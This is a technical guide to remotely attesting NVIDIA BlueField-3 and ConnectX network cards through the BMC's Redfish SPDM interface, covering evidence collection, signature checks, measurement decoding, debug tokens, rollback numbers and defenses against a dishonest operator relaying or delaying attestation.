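- **Bluefield_ERoT** is the external root of trust for the BMC, a separate security chip. Its measurements concern the BMC.

Bluefield_ERoT and Bluefield_DPU_IRoT both return an NVIDIA certificate chain and a valid signature. Software that queries Bluefield_ERoT by mistake would therefore pass every cryptographic check but get no information about the network engine or the Arm cores. The right target for the DPU is Bluefield_DPU_IRoT, although NVIDIA's phrase "Arm components" could mean a little boot firmware or much more. Only the individual entries can show which.

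Collecting evidence from both targets makes sense because the BMC can restart the DPU and push a new boot stream into it. But the two targets sign with different keys, and NVIDIA describes no signed link between their responses. An operator could return the DPU's measurements from one card and the BMC's from another. To treat them as a pair, a verifier has to know beforehand which two keys belong to the same board.

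### The Redfish procedure

Redfish requests are ordinary web requests to the BMC. To collect the DPU's measurements at indices 2 and 5, the client sends these, in order:

```
GET  /redfish/v1/ComponentIntegrity

GET  /redfish/v1/Chassis/Bluefield_DPU_IRoT/Certificates/CertChain

POST /redfish/v1/ComponentIntegrity/Bluefield_DPU_IRoT/Actions/
     ComponentIntegrity.SPDMGetSignedMeasurements
     { "SlotId": 0,
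       "MeasurementIndices": [2, 5],
       "Nonce": "<64 hexadecimal digits>" }

GET  /redfish/v1/TaskService/Tasks/<id>

GET  /redfish/v1/ComponentIntegrity/Bluefield_DPU_IRoT/Actions/
     ComponentIntegrity.SPDMGetSignedMeasurements/data
```

The first request lists the targets and the second fetches the certificate chain. The third starts the measurement; the BMC creates a task for it and returns the task's number. The client then repeats the fourth request until the task's state is "Completed", and downloads the result with the fifth. If the client leaves out the list of indices, the BMC requests all of them.

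NVIDIA's sample command for selected indices addresses a target called HGX_IRoT_NIC_0, which is not one of the two on a BlueField. It also contains a complete sample nonce, and a script that copied this nonce would accept any old response recorded with it. The verifier has to generate 32 new random bytes for each request and remember them. It also has to include this nonce in the request, because otherwise, under DMTF's rules for this Redfish action, the requester, here the BMC, chooses one itself and the verifier can't tell whether the response is new.

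The download address does not contain the task number, so if two clients query the same card at about the same time, one might download the other's result. A client can detect this by checking the result for its own nonce.

The interface supports only slot 0, which holds NVIDIA's chain. That suits an outside inspector, but a tenant that has installed its own certificates in another slot cannot request them this way. This may matter less than it seems, because SPDM 1.1 allows a device only one key pair per signature algorithm for its hardware identity, however many chains it stores. A tenant's chain would presumably end in the same key as NVIDIA's, so the tenant could check a slot 0 signature against its own chain.

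### Who can log in

The client also needs a login for the BMC. NVIDIA's examples use the root account, whose password the operator normally holds. The operator has good reason not to share it with a tenant or an inspector, who could then restart the DPU or change its software. The sample commands turn off the check of the BMC's web certificate, so someone who intercepts the connection could read the password, though they still couldn't forge the measurements.

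It is safer for the operator to run a small service that accepts a nonce from the verifier, posts it to the BMC, and returns the certificate chain and the download. The verifier loses very little, since it had no reason to trust the BMC and does all the checking itself. It can't make unannounced checks this way, but direct access wouldn't allow them either, because the BMC records every measurement request in its event log.

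### Checking the download

The result is a short block of text that encodes the signed measurements. For SPDM 1.1, DMTF defines the decoded data as the GET_MEASUREMENTS requests and responses, one after another, with the signature at the end. The BMC queries the card for each selected index and puts the verifier's nonce only in the last request.

Suppose the verifier selects indices 2 and 5, the BMC sends one request for each, both measurements are 64-byte hashes, and the card adds no optional data. The download then has 363 bytes:

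| Part | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Request for index 2 | 4 |
| Response with measurement 2 | 113 |
| Request for index 5, with the verifier's nonce and the slot number | 37 |
| Response with measurement 5 | 113 |
| Signature | 96 |

Each response consists of an 8-byte header, a 71-byte measurement block, the card's 32-byte nonce and a 2-byte length field for optional data. The measurement block holds the hash and 7 bytes that give its index, type and size.

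The signature covers the first 267 bytes. The verifier hashes them and checks the signature with the public key from the leaf certificate. Many cryptographic libraries hash their input automatically. The verifier should pass these libraries the 267 bytes, not the hash, because hashing twice would make it reject a valid signature.

NVIDIA's documentation is not entirely clear about which hash function to use. Its list of algorithms gives SHA-384, but its sample output for the BlueField gives SHA-512. These conflict because DMTF defines that output field as the hash used for the signature. The BMC may be reporting the hash function that SPDM negotiates separately for the measurements. A developer can try both functions on a real card, since a genuine signature will verify under only one of them, and then allow only that function for that card model.

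A valid signature shows that the card took part in this exchange, but the BMC wrote the requests. The verifier therefore has to inspect them as well:

- The last request must contain the verifier's own nonce and slot number 0.
- The requests must cover every index that the verifier wants. A dishonest BMC can't remove an answer from a signed series, but it can avoid requesting an index with an embarrassing value.
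- Every measurement must come from the signed bytes. The text around them, which includes the names of the algorithms and the SPDM version, has no signature.

For these reasons, requesting all indices at once is better. The signed request then contains the code for "all measurements", and the card determines which measurements the list includes. A single request also avoids mixing values from different moments. SPDM 1.2 lets a card flag that a measurement changed during a series of requests, but SPDM 1.1 does not.

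If the signature fails, the card may have restarted with different firmware after the verifier fetched the chain, which would have given it a new leaf key. The verifier can check this by fetching the chain again and repeating the request with a new nonce.

### ConnectX cards

A ConnectX card has no BMC of its own, so the server's BMC has to query it. The Redfish action is part of a DMTF standard and isn't limited to BlueField. The server maker HPE documents the same action for a storage controller, with and without a nonce. The target name HGX_IRoT_NIC_0 in NVIDIA's sample command also suggests that BMCs on NVIDIA's multi-GPU HGX systems offer network cards as targets. Support for a ConnectX card in a particular server depends on who supplies its BMC software, so a verifier should check for it before relying on this route.

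Open-source support is still developing. *SPDM attestation E2E findings from Renode testing* (Beihl, 2026) reports on tests of OpenBMC, a free operating system for BMCs, with an emulated BMC and an emulated SPDM device. The 14 test scenarios included a successful attestation, a device with the wrong key and devices that the BMC couldn't reach. The BMC fetched the certificates, challenged the device and published the result through Redfish. An operator can use this result to check its own hardware, but an outsider who doesn't trust the operator needs the signed measurements themselves, because the result is only the BMC's statement that a check succeeded.

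### What a dishonest BMC can do

Even if the operator has replaced the BMC's software or put its own machine between the BMC and the verifier, neither the BMC nor that machine can forge the card's signature, change a hash without breaking the signature, or reuse an old answer for a new nonce. The private key is in the PSC, and the BMC never has it.

However, it can refuse to answer. Management networks sometimes fail, and the verifier cannot distinguish a failure from a refusal. If the verifier accepted missing answers, an operator could hide a problem by never answering. A reasonable policy is to retry a few times, each with a new nonce, and treat the card as unverified until it answers.

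Delaying the nonce is more dangerous. For example, a card might be running an outdated version of NVIDIA's firmware with a known security hole. The BMC can hold back the nonce while the operator restarts the card with the current version. The BMC then passes the nonce on, the card signs measurements of the current version, and the operator restores the old one. The signature is genuine and newer than the nonce, but the measurements describe a state that lasted only a few minutes.

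The verifier can prevent this by setting a deadline shorter than the card's restart time and checking at unpredictable times. A tenant with a running job is also protected, because a restart interrupts the server's network connection and would probably make the training run stall or fail. An inspector who isn't running anything on the cluster has to rely on the deadline.

### Two cards and one answer

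The operator can also forward the nonce to a different card. Suppose card B carries a server's training traffic and runs the outdated firmware, while card A is the same model with current firmware and sits in an idle spare machine.

1. The verifier sends a nonce to what it believes is card B's BMC.
2. The operator's software forwards the nonce to card A's BMC.
3. Card A signs its measurements together with the nonce.
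4. The operator's software returns card A's certificate chain and signed measurements.

Every check so far succeeds. The chain leads to NVIDIA, the nonce is right, the signature matches the leaf key, and the hashes are those of current firmware. The evidence is true, but it describes card A. The nonce doesn't rule this out, because it shows when a card signed, not where the card is. DMTF leaves device identification to the transport layer, outside the SPDM specification, and here the operator runs the transport.

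The response time won't reveal the detour either. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of optical fiber, so a card in a building one kilometer away adds roughly 10 microseconds to the round trip. The BMC collects measurements in a background task that the client has to poll, and the time this takes surely varies by much more.

An operator needs this relay only to hide something that card B's measurements would expose, such as outdated or modified firmware or a debugging mode. If the operator can alter the Linux system on card B without changing any measured value, card B can return its own signed measurements.

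### An inventory of device keys

The simplest defense is a list of which card belongs in which server. Each card has its own permanent L4 certificate, so a verifier checking for card B's key will reject an answer from card A. This works today on the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3, and needs only the certificates the cards already return.

The list can be wrong from the beginning if the operator supplies it, because the operator can enter card A's key for card B's server. The verifier can still require different keys for every server, so that one clean card can't answer queries meant for a hundred bad ones. It should also query all the cards at nearly the same time, so that the operator can't move or reinstall cards between queries. The operator then needs one spare card for each card it wants to hide, which would be expensive across a whole cluster but cheap for a few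 chosen servers.

The operator's list of cards may also be incomplete. The server could send its traffic through a network card the operator never mentioned, even if every listed card returns good measurements. A tenant that controls the server's operating system can list the devices it sees and confirm which one its traffic uses, but a remote inspector without access to the server cannot.

### Asking over PCI Express

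A tenant that rents a whole server could bypass the BMC if its own operating system queried the card over PCI Express. The standard method is Data Object Exchange, a mailbox in the device's configuration space. *spdm: Introduce library to authenticate devices*, a patch posted for the Linux kernel, adds support for SPDM 1.0 to 1.3 and lists this mailbox as one of the transports it can use. The response would then come through a known slot in the server running the tenant's job.

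This defeats an operator that has tampered only with the BMC or the management network. It is weaker if card B's firmware is malicious, because card B could receive the query in its mailbox, forward it to card A over the network, and return card A's response. On a virtual machine, the operator's virtualization software could do the same, since it controls which devices appear in the tenant's system.

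NVIDIA's documentation does not list Data Object Exchange for SPDM on these cards. It names MCTP, which can run over PCI Express or slower management buses, but doesn't specify the physical connection. The usual requester would be a BMC anyway, so a tenant can't count on Data Object Exchange today. The tenant can check a particular card for the mailbox among the PCI Express capabilities that Linux lists, but the mailbox alone wouldn't prove that the card accepts SPDM requests through it.

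### Keys tied to the traffic

A more thorough solution would make the training traffic depend on a key that only the attested card holds. If card A signed the evidence and the traffic needed card A's key, card B could not handle the traffic alone, so the operator would have to send all of it through card A.

SPDM has the beginnings of such a mechanism. Its KEY_EXCHANGE command lets a requester and a device agree on secret session keys, which other protocols may use to protect their own data. NVIDIA's list of supported commands does not include KEY_EXCHANGE. NVIDIA's *Secure Messages using SPDM* (2025) offers support "upon request" for two related DMTF standards on encrypted SPDM messages. That encryption would protect the management messages, but NVIDIA describes no way to extend it to the traffic.

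Using the hash of a traffic key as the nonce wouldn't show that the card holds the key, because the card signs whatever nonce it receives. The 8-byte context field in DMTF's version 1.4 has the same weakness, as it also comes from the requester. The key would have to come from the card. The signed part of an SPDM response has room for up to 1,024 bytes of the device's own data, and a card could put the public half of a traffic key there, or report its hash as a measurement. Nothing in NVIDIA's descriptions suggests that its cards do either.

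The key would also have to protect the right connection. A BlueField can encrypt traffic between servers, and card A could hold the key. But card B might sit between the GPU and card A, copy the unencrypted gradients, and pass them to card A for encryption. To prevent this, the server and card A would also need to share a key for the PCI Express link. Having the programs on the servers encrypt their own data may be easier than arranging either key.

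### Physical inspection

An on-site inspector can remove much of the uncertainty without any new feature from NVIDIA. They can open the server, see which card the network cables lead to, and connect their own laptop directly to that card's management port. If they suspect that the operator has modified the BMC to relay queries, they can move the card to their own test server and query it there. They then record the L4 key and the server's position and check them against the operator's list.

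Matching the card to its certificate would be easier if the certificate contained the serial number printed on the card. SPDM 1.1 defines an optional certificate field for the manufacturer, product and serial number. NVIDIA's certificate descriptions do not mention this field, so the inspector should check for it in a real certificate before relying on it.

An inspector can't open every server in a large cluster, but can check a random sample of cards. If the operator has swapped 1 percent of the cards, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one swapped card. The operator must hand over its list of keys before the inspector draws the sample, since otherwise it could correct the entries for those 300 cards. Sampling is much less likely to catch an operator that has swapped only two or three cards, which may be enough to copy something valuable.

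The result can become outdated as soon as the inspector leaves, because the operator can then move a recorded card to a spare machine. Tamper-evident seals on the servers, or repeated visits at unpredictable times, make this riskier for the operator. Seals need regular checks, and technicians have to break them whenever a card fails, so the inspector needs a procedure for registering replacements.

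## Reading the measurements of a ConnectX card

After checking the signature, the verifier has a set of numbered entries, mostly hashes and short numbers. The SPDM standard specifies the format of each entry but little of its content. DMTF lets device makers choose what to report at indices 1 to 239. It reserves index 253 for a manifest that can describe the device's entries, but NVIDIA's ConnectX measurement lists don't include one. So a verifier needs NVIDIA's documentation to know what an entry means, such as that index 11 on a ConnectX-8 is a hash of the NIC firmware.

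### The format of an entry

Each entry has seven bytes of description, followed by the value:

| Field | Bytes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Index | 1 | The number of the entry |
| Specification | 1 | 0x01 on all ConnectX cards, meaning DMTF's format |
| Measurement size | 2 | The length of everything after this field |
| Type | 1 | What the card measured, and in what form |
| Value size | 2 | The length of the value |
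| Value | Varies | A hash or raw data |

The prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number. In the type byte, the highest bit is 0 for a hash and 1 for raw data, and the other seven bits give the subject. NVIDIA's lists use these types:

- 0x01 is a hash of firmware.
- 0x02 is a hash of hardware configuration, such as straps.
- 0x03 is a hash of firmware configuration.
- 0x81 and 0x83 are raw values about firmware and firmware configuration.

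Suppose a ConnectX-8 returns this entry:

```
01  01  07 00  83  04 00  00 03 00 01
```

The index is 1 and the specification is DMTF's. SPDM puts the lowest byte of a number first, so "07 00" means that 7 bytes follow. The type, 0x83, indicates a raw value about firmware configuration, and the value is 4 bytes long. At this index, NVIDIA puts the patch number in the lowest byte, the minor version in the middle two and the major version in the highest, so the value represents version 1.3.0 of the measurement list.

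NVIDIA's measurement types don't always match the contents of the entries. On the ConnectX-7, a hash of fuses and straps has type 0x01, although DMTF has a separate type for hardware configuration. The ConnectX-8 reports its model identifiers as raw firmware values. It also reports its FWIDs as raw data, although they are hashes, probably because DMTF requires every entry of a hash type to have the length of the agreed measurement hash. The FWIDs use SHA-384, while the other hashes use SHA-512. A verifier should identify an entry by card model, list version and index, and use the type and size only to confirm that it has the right one.

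### Finding the list version

The same index can mean different things on two cards of the same model. NVIDIA has changed its lists several times, and NVIDIA explains that the version entry exists so that it can do this "gracefully". These are the ConnectX-8 indices whose meaning changed:

| Index | List 1.0.0 | List 1.1.0 | List 1.2.0 | List 1.3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | FWID-0 | Reserved, all bits 1 | Debug token status | Debug token status |
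| 15 | FWID-1 | FWID-0 | FWID-0 | FWID-0 |
| 16 | PCI identifiers | FWID-1 | FWID-1 | FWID-1 |
| 17 | None | PCI identifiers | PCI identifiers | PCI identifiers |
| 18 | None | PLDM identifiers | Reserved | Minimum security versions |
| 50 | None | None | Debug token configuration | Debug token configuration |
| 51 | None | None | PLDM identifiers | PLDM identifiers |

Index 14 is the easiest to misread. It is a reserved value in list 1.1.0 and the debug token status in list 1.2.0, but it has the same type and 4-byte size in both, so checking the format won't reveal a mistake. Software that reads the reserved value as a debug token status would report that every kind of debug token is in use. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because software written for list 1.1.0 might ignore index 14 and miss a real debug token on a newer card.

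The version is at index 1 on the ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements* lists it at the same index on the BlueField-3. On the ConnectX-7 it is at index 6, except in the oldest list, which has no version entry. A verifier can distinguish these layouts by the first entry, which is a 64-byte hash on a ConnectX-7 and a 4-byte raw value on the other cards.

A verifier should also set a minimum list version. Otherwise an operator could install older NVIDIA firmware that reports an older list, and the entries for debug tokens would disappear. It is hard to tell which firmware meets this minimum. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* record a change to version 1.1 of the measurements report in firmware 40.46.1006. The notes don't mention SPDM again up to 40.48.1000, nor do those for 40.50.1002. The easiest way to find the first firmware with list 1.3.0 is therefore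 to query an updated card.

### ConnectX-7

Attestation came to the ConnectX-7 with firmware 28.38.1002, according to NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features*. The card has had three lists since then, and the first five entries are the same in all of them:

| Index | List 1.0.0 | List 1.1.0 | List 1.2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M-0: fuses and straps | M-0 | M-0 |
| 2 | M-1: first mutable code | M-1 | M-1 |
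| 3 | M-2: secondary boot sequencing code | M-2 | M-2 |
| 4 | M-3: runtime code | M-3 | M-3 |
| 5 | M-4: hashes manifest | M-4 | M-4 |
| 6 | None | List version | List version |
| 7 | None | PCI identifiers | Debug token status |
| 8 | None | None | PCI identifiers |

M-3 covers the code that runs while the card handles traffic. The verifier also needs M-1 and M-2, because altered boot code could start different runtime code or report a false hash for it. NVIDIA does not explain the "hashes manifest" in M-4. It is probably a table of hashes for the parts of the firmware image. If so, M-4 would also cover parts that have no measurement of their own.

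NVIDIA publishes reference values for every entry except M-0. An inspector can still record M-0 on a first visit and ask for an explanation if it changes.

List 1.1.0 applies to firmware released after April 2025. List 1.2.0 has probably shipped too, although NVIDIA's description still assigns it to "future firmware releases". In its October 2025 release notes for firmware 28.47.1026, NVIDIA (2025) said that the card's measurement reporting now complied with "version 1.2.0 of the SPDM specification", and linked to the ConnectX-7 measurement list. NVIDIA most likely meant version 1.2.0 of the list, because its attestation guide gives SPDM 1.1 for this card. A verifier can check which list a card uses by reading index 6, where list 1.2.0 would appear as the bytes 00 02 00 01.

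On a ConnectX-7, lists before 1.2.0 have no entry that shows whether a debug token is active. None of the three lists includes a firmware version or a security version number, so to reject old firmware, a verifier needs the hashes of the releases it should reject.

### ConnectX-8

List 1.3.0 on the ConnectX-8 has 51 indices, but 31 of them are reserved and contain only the byte 0xFF. Of the other 20, 17 have reference values, which NVIDIA publishes through an online service. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes all of them:

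| Group | Index | Content | Bytes | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 1 | List version | 4 | Yes |
| Firmware | 2 | Hash of PSC firmware | 64 | Yes |
| | 11 | Hash of NIC firmware | 64 | Yes |
| Configuration | 3 | Hash of OEM platform firmware configuration | 64 | Yes |
| | 4 | Hash of OEM NIC firmware configuration | 64 | Yes |
| | 5 | Hash of NVIDIA platform firmware configuration | 64 | Yes |
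| | 6 | Hash of NVIDIA NIC firmware configuration | 64 | Yes |
| | 12 | Hash of hardware configuration | 64 | Yes |
| | 13 | Hash of instance-based hardware configuration | 64 | No |
| Versions | 7 | Platform firmware version | 9 | Yes |
| | 8 | NIC firmware version | 3 | Yes |
| | 9 | Platform security version number | 3 | Yes |
| | 10 | NIC security version number | 1 | Yes |
| | 18 | Minimum security version numbers | 3 | No |
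| Debugging | 14 | Debug token status | 4 | Yes, all zeros |
| | 50 | Debug token configuration | 92 | No |
| DICE | 15 | FWID-0 | 48 | Yes |
| | 16 | FWID-1 | 48 | Yes |
| Model | 17 | PCI identifiers | 9 | Yes |
| | 51 | PLDM identifiers | Varies | Yes |
| Reserved | 19–49 | 0xFF | 1 each | No |

According to NVIDIA, the reserved entries appear only under SPDM 1.1. A verifier should therefore not require 51 entries, because a card updated to a newer SPDM version would return 20.

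Index 11 matters most for training traffic because it measures the NIC firmware, which controls the network engine. Index 2 covers the security processor that signs the evidence, so the verifier needs both measurements. NVIDIA does not define "platform" firmware, but the term probably means the PSC's firmware and bootloader.

**Configuration.** Indices 3 and 4 presumably cover settings chosen by the OEM (original equipment manufacturer), a company such as a server maker that sells NVIDIA's cards in its own products. Indices 5 and 6 presumably cover settings chosen by NVIDIA. All four have reference values, so they probably leave out settings that an operator can freely change. Otherwise, any card whose operator chose unusual settings would fail the comparison.

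Index 13 is a hash of what NVIDIA calls instance-based configuration, which is specific to each card and so has no reference value. The verifier can record the hash when it first accepts a card and check later for changes, but the hash alone does not show which setting changed.

The version numbers are easier to use in a policy than hashes, but NVIDIA doesn't fully explain their layout. For example, storing each number in firmware version 40.46.1006 separately would take four bytes, because 1006 doesn't fit in one, but the measurement at index 8 has only three. Unless a developer works out the encoding from real cards, the verifier should compare the whole value with NVIDIA's reference instead of decoding it.

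**Identifiers.** Index 17 contains the vendor, device, subsystem vendor and subsystem numbers that a PCI Express device presents to a server. Index 51 repeats them in a format based on PLDM, a family of standards for managing components, and may add a product code. These numbers identify the model, so two cards of the same model would normally return the same ones.

Index 50 is more useful for recognizing a particular card. It includes 64 bits of a device identifier that NVIDIA calls the ECID, and the signature covers them. An inspector could record them next to the L4 public key. The rest of the entry appears to be the information needed to request a debug token, including the firmware version, a configuration identifier and a nonce. The nonce would explain why NVIDIA publishes no reference value for this index.

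### Decoding the debug token status

A debug token is a signed file that unlocks debugging or special firmware on one device. NVIDIA or a customer may have a legitimate reason to use one when a card malfunctions. During a training run, however, an unlocked card could execute code or expose memory in ways its normal firmware would not allow.

The status word has 32 bits and covers three kinds of token, each with two bits. The lower bit of a pair is 1 if someone has applied the token since the last reset, and the upper bit is 1 if the token is in use now. Suppose index 14 contains the bytes `0D 00 00 00`. The lowest byte comes first, so the number is 0x0000000D, or 13, which is 1 + 4 + 8. Bits 0, 2 and 3 are therefore 1:

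| Bit | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Runtime token for customer support, applied since reset | 1 |
| 1 | Runtime token in use | 0 |
| 2 | Debug firmware token, applied since reset | 1 |
| 3 | Debug firmware token in use | 1 |
| 4 | FRC token, applied since reset | 0 |
| 5 | FRC token in use | 0 |
| 6–31 | Reserved | 0 |

Someone applied a customer support token after the last reset, but it is no longer in use. A debug firmware token is still in use. There is no sign of an FRC token (NVIDIA does not spell out the abbreviation). The verifier should reject this card, even if the operator says a technician was fixing a fault, and check it again after a clean restart.

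The simplest rule is to accept only an all-zero word, which is also NVIDIA's reference value. This rule protects against the mistake of reading the four bytes in the wrong order. Software with that bug would read the set bits as bits 24, 26 and 27, and would accept the card if it ignored the reserved bits.

A zero word does not rule out a token having been applied during an earlier boot. An operator could apply a token, copy something from the card's memory and restart the card before the next check. If the operator also altered the firmware in flash storage, the firmware hashes should reveal the change after the restart, but they would not reveal the copying. DMTF's current specification has a standard entry for debugging, at index 254, with a bit that shows whether invasive debugging has been active since the device left manufacturing. NVIDIA's ConnectX lists have no equivalent.

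It is also unclear when the card updates the word. NVIDIA distinguishes between a token applied since reset and one in use now, which only makes sense if the status can change while the card is running. The card presumably updates the word after boot, even though NVIDIA doesn't list the SPDM capability for taking new measurements on request. A developer with a token could test this by querying a card before and after applying the token.

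### Catching outdated firmware

An old firmware release can pass most of the checks described so far. NVIDIA signed it, so secure boot accepts it, and its hash matches the reference value that NVIDIA published for that release. If the release has a known security hole, an attacker may be able to take over the card after it boots. Deliberately returning to such a release is called a rollback.

NVIDIA raises a firmware's security version number when it fixes a security flaw, so a verifier can require at least a certain number without listing every bad release. Index 10 contains the number for the running NIC firmware. Index 18 contains the minimum numbers for the PSC bootloader (lowest byte), the PSC firmware (next byte) and the NIC firmware (highest byte). A card should refuse firmware whose number is below its minimum.

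Suppose NVIDIA fixes a serious flaw in the NIC firmware and raises its security version number from 4 to 5. These numbers are invented. A verifier then queries three cards:

| | Card A | Card B | Card C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid NVIDIA firmware signature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NIC firmware hash matches a published release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Index 10: running NIC firmware | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Index 18: bytes received | 02 03 04 | 02 03 04 | 02 03 05 |
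| Minimum for NIC firmware | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Card A is running the vulnerable firmware, and the verifier rejects it because 4 is less than 5. Card B has the fix, but its minimum is still 4, so the operator could reinstall the old firmware after the check. Card C should block that downgrade.

An operator could delay the nonce while it temporarily installs fixed firmware. Card B would then accept the old version again, but card C would not, so a strict verifier should check the minimum version as well as the running one. NVIDIA's list doesn't explain how the minimum rises, or whether the operator has to request it, so an operator may need time to comply.

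The platform numbers are harder to compare. Index 9 has three bytes, but NVIDIA doesn't specify which component each one belongs to. They may follow the order of index 18, although that entry includes a byte for the NIC, which already has its own number at index 10. The verifier can still compare index 9 with its reference value.

A security version number is also a coarse measure, because two releases could have the same number even though one contains security improvements that the other lacks. NVIDIA's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes*, for example, recommend firmware 40.50.1002 for its "security hardening enhancements" but don't give its security version number. A verifier that knows a release is unsafe should also reject its hash, whatever its number.

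If the flaw is in the PSC's own firmware, an attacker who has exploited it may be able to sign false version numbers, so the verifier should also reject any certificate chain that contains the old firmware's FWIDs.

### How the ConnectX-9 differs

Only lists 1.2.0 and 1.3.0 are available for the ConnectX-9, and most entries match those of the ConnectX-8. One difference is that index 12, the hash of the hardware configuration, has no reference value on the ConnectX-9, so 16 of the 20 entries in use have one. A verifier that requires a match at index 12 on both models would reject every ConnectX-9, so it should treat the entry like index 13 and watch for changes.

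The debug token configuration at index 50 also differs. NVIDIA describes it as a 168-byte structure in which each field has a label and a length. One value is a "ratchet", probably a counter that only increases so that old tokens stop working. However, in revision 6.0 of the same document, NVIDIA described a 92-byte structure for this card, like the one on the ConnectX-8. Both descriptions apply to list 1.3.0, so software can't determine the format from the list version and should read the size field before decoding the entry.

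### What the entries leave out

The firmware hashes are taken at boot, so they don't reveal an attacker who later exploits a bug and changes the code in the card's working memory. DMTF's current specification requires a device to make the requester start a new SPDM exchange after measured code or configuration changes at runtime. This helps with an ordinary update, which the firmware carries out itself, but an attacker's change to memory would probably not trigger a new exchange.

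After an update, a card may have new firmware in storage while the old firmware is still running. DMTF's specification now lets a requester choose between current and pending values, but NVIDIA's ConnectX lists don't specify which firmware the card hashes then. It seems more likely to be the running firmware, and a restart removes the doubt.

No entry covers the rules that determine where packets go. ConnectX-8 firmware lets software match packets, rewrite parts of their headers and steer flows, and some of its load balancing depends on configuration parameters. Two cards with identical firmware hashes could therefore treat the same training traffic differently. For example, one of them might send gradients to the intended server and also send a copy elsewhere. A tenant that controls the whole server may be able to inspect these rules from its own operating system, but a tenant in a virtual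 machine usually can't see the operator's configuration.

The measurements also omit user programs. The ConnectX-8, like the BlueField-3, has a Data Path Accelerator that can run them. NVIDIA's release notes give a limit of 30 processes on the accelerator, including the card's own congestion-control programs. Firmware 40.47.1026 added a manifest of these applications' permissions, but the measurement list has no entry for the manifest or the programs. A matching NIC firmware hash therefore doesn't rule out extra code running on the accelerator, close to the traffic.

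The same release added an interface for writing the master key for PSP, a protocol that a card can use to encrypt network traffic. The card uses this key to generate the keys for individual connections. Anyone who knows the master key might be able to derive those keys and decrypt recorded traffic. No measurement shows who wrote the key or whether someone kept a copy.

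## Reading the measurements of a BlueField-3

A BlueField-3 reports fewer things than a ConnectX-8, and NVIDIA publishes no reference value for more than half of them. Its measurement list exists in only one version, 1.0.0, which NVIDIA describes as follows:

| Index | Content | Type | Bytes | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List version | 0x83 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | Hash of PSC firmware | 0x01 | 64 | Yes |
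| 3 | Hash of NIC firmware | 0x01 | 64 | Yes |
| 4 | Hash of Arm firmware | 0x01 | 64 | Yes |
| 5 | Hash of instance-based NIC rollback counters | 0x02 | 64 | No |
| 6 | Hash of instance-based Arm rollback counters | 0x02 | 64 | No |
| 7 | Hash of instance-based NIC security configuration | 0x02 | 64 | No |
| 8 | Hash of instance-based Arm security configuration | 0x02 | 64 | No |
| 9 | Hash of instance-based security configuration, PSC first mutable code | 0x02 | 64 | No |
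| 10 | Hash of instance-based security configuration, PSC runtime firmware | 0x02 | 64 | No |
| 11 | Device identifier | 0x81 | 50 | Yes |

The entries have the same format as on a ConnectX card but are in different positions. For example, the NIC firmware hash is at index 3 on a BlueField-3 and index 11 on a ConnectX-8. The device identifier holds the same nine bytes of PCI numbers as on the ConnectX-8, followed by 41 zero bytes, so software that accepts only nine bytes would reject a good BlueField-3.

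When the BMC requests all the measurements at once, the 11 entries total 707 bytes. The download also includes the request, the header, the card's nonce and the signature, which bring it to 882 bytes if the card adds no optional data. If the length differs, the developer should find out why before decoding the download.

### The firmware hashes

Index 4 has no counterpart on a ConnectX card. It covers "ARM Firmware", a term that NVIDIA doesn't define.

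No entry contains a readable firmware version, so the verifier has to identify the card's release by finding the published reference values that match its hashes. The BMC can help with the search. According to NVIDIA's *Change Log History*, it has been able to report the card's firmware versions without the Arm operating system since release 25.10-LTSU1. The report is unsigned, but the verifier needs it only as a hint, because the hashes won't match if the BMC reports the wrong release.

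Installing the standard BlueField image can change several of these hashes. Since version 4.7.0 of the BlueField software, the installation also updates the NIC firmware by default, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes Change Log History*. An operator who only wanted to reinstall Linux may therefore also change the value at index 3.

### Hashes without a reference value

The verifier needs to record the six instance-based hashes when it first accepts the card and compare later responses with them, as it does with index 13 on a ConnectX-8.

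The baseline shows only whether something has changed. Suppose a verifier records the following values, shortened here to two invented digits. NVIDIA then releases an update, and afterwards the operator either tightens or weakens a security setting:

| Entry | At intake | After the update | If the operator tightens a setting | If the operator weakens a setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index 3: NIC firmware | a1 | b7 | b7 | b7 |
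| Index 5: NIC rollback counters | 4c | 9e | 9e | 9e |
| Index 7: NIC security configuration | 30 | 30 | d2 | 6f |

The verifier can confirm that the new firmware is genuine by looking up b7 among NVIDIA's reference values, but it can't look up 9e, d2 or 6f. The change at index 5 fits an update that raised a rollback counter, but the verifier can't tell from the hashes alone that d2 is a safer setting than 6f.

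A baseline also reflects any bad settings the card had when the hashes were recorded. If the operator weakened a setting the day before, the verifier will accept the weak setting and raise an alarm when somebody repairs it. An inspector should therefore record the hashes after configuring the card personally or watching a technician do it. A tenant who rents a server for a month rarely has that chance. The tenant can record the hashes on the first day and check that they stay the same until the last, which is useful but doesn't reveal the operator's earlier choices.

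NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements*, written for switch trays, tells verifiers to ignore any measurement without a reference value. That is reasonable for an operator that only wants to know whether its supplier delivered genuine firmware, but on a BlueField-3 it would mean ignoring all information about rollback counters and security settings.

The lack of a common value is a better explanation for the six entries missing from the BlueField-3 reference file than the one in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest*. That page says the file includes only measurements that affect the security of the device, but four of the six missing entries have "security configuration" in their names.

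### A baseline for 4,096 cards

If each card in a training cluster of 4,096 BlueField-3 cards needs its own six values, the verifier has to store 4,096 × 6 = 24,576 hashes. At 64 bytes each, they take up about 1.6 megabytes, so storing them is easy, but explaining why they change is harder.

Suppose NVIDIA fixes one flaw in the NIC firmware and another in the Arm firmware, and the update raises both rollback counters on every card in the cluster. The changes at indices 5 and 6 produce 8,192 legitimate mismatches. During the same maintenance, the operator weakens the Arm security configuration on three cards, which adds three mismatches at index 8.

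A verifier that responds to the update by recording a new baseline for every entry would also accept those three changes. It should instead work out beforehand which entries the update should change and accept new values only for those. The other 16,384 values should stay the same, so the three changes at index 8 would stand out. To find out which entries an update changes, the verifier can install it on its own test card and compare the measurements before and after.

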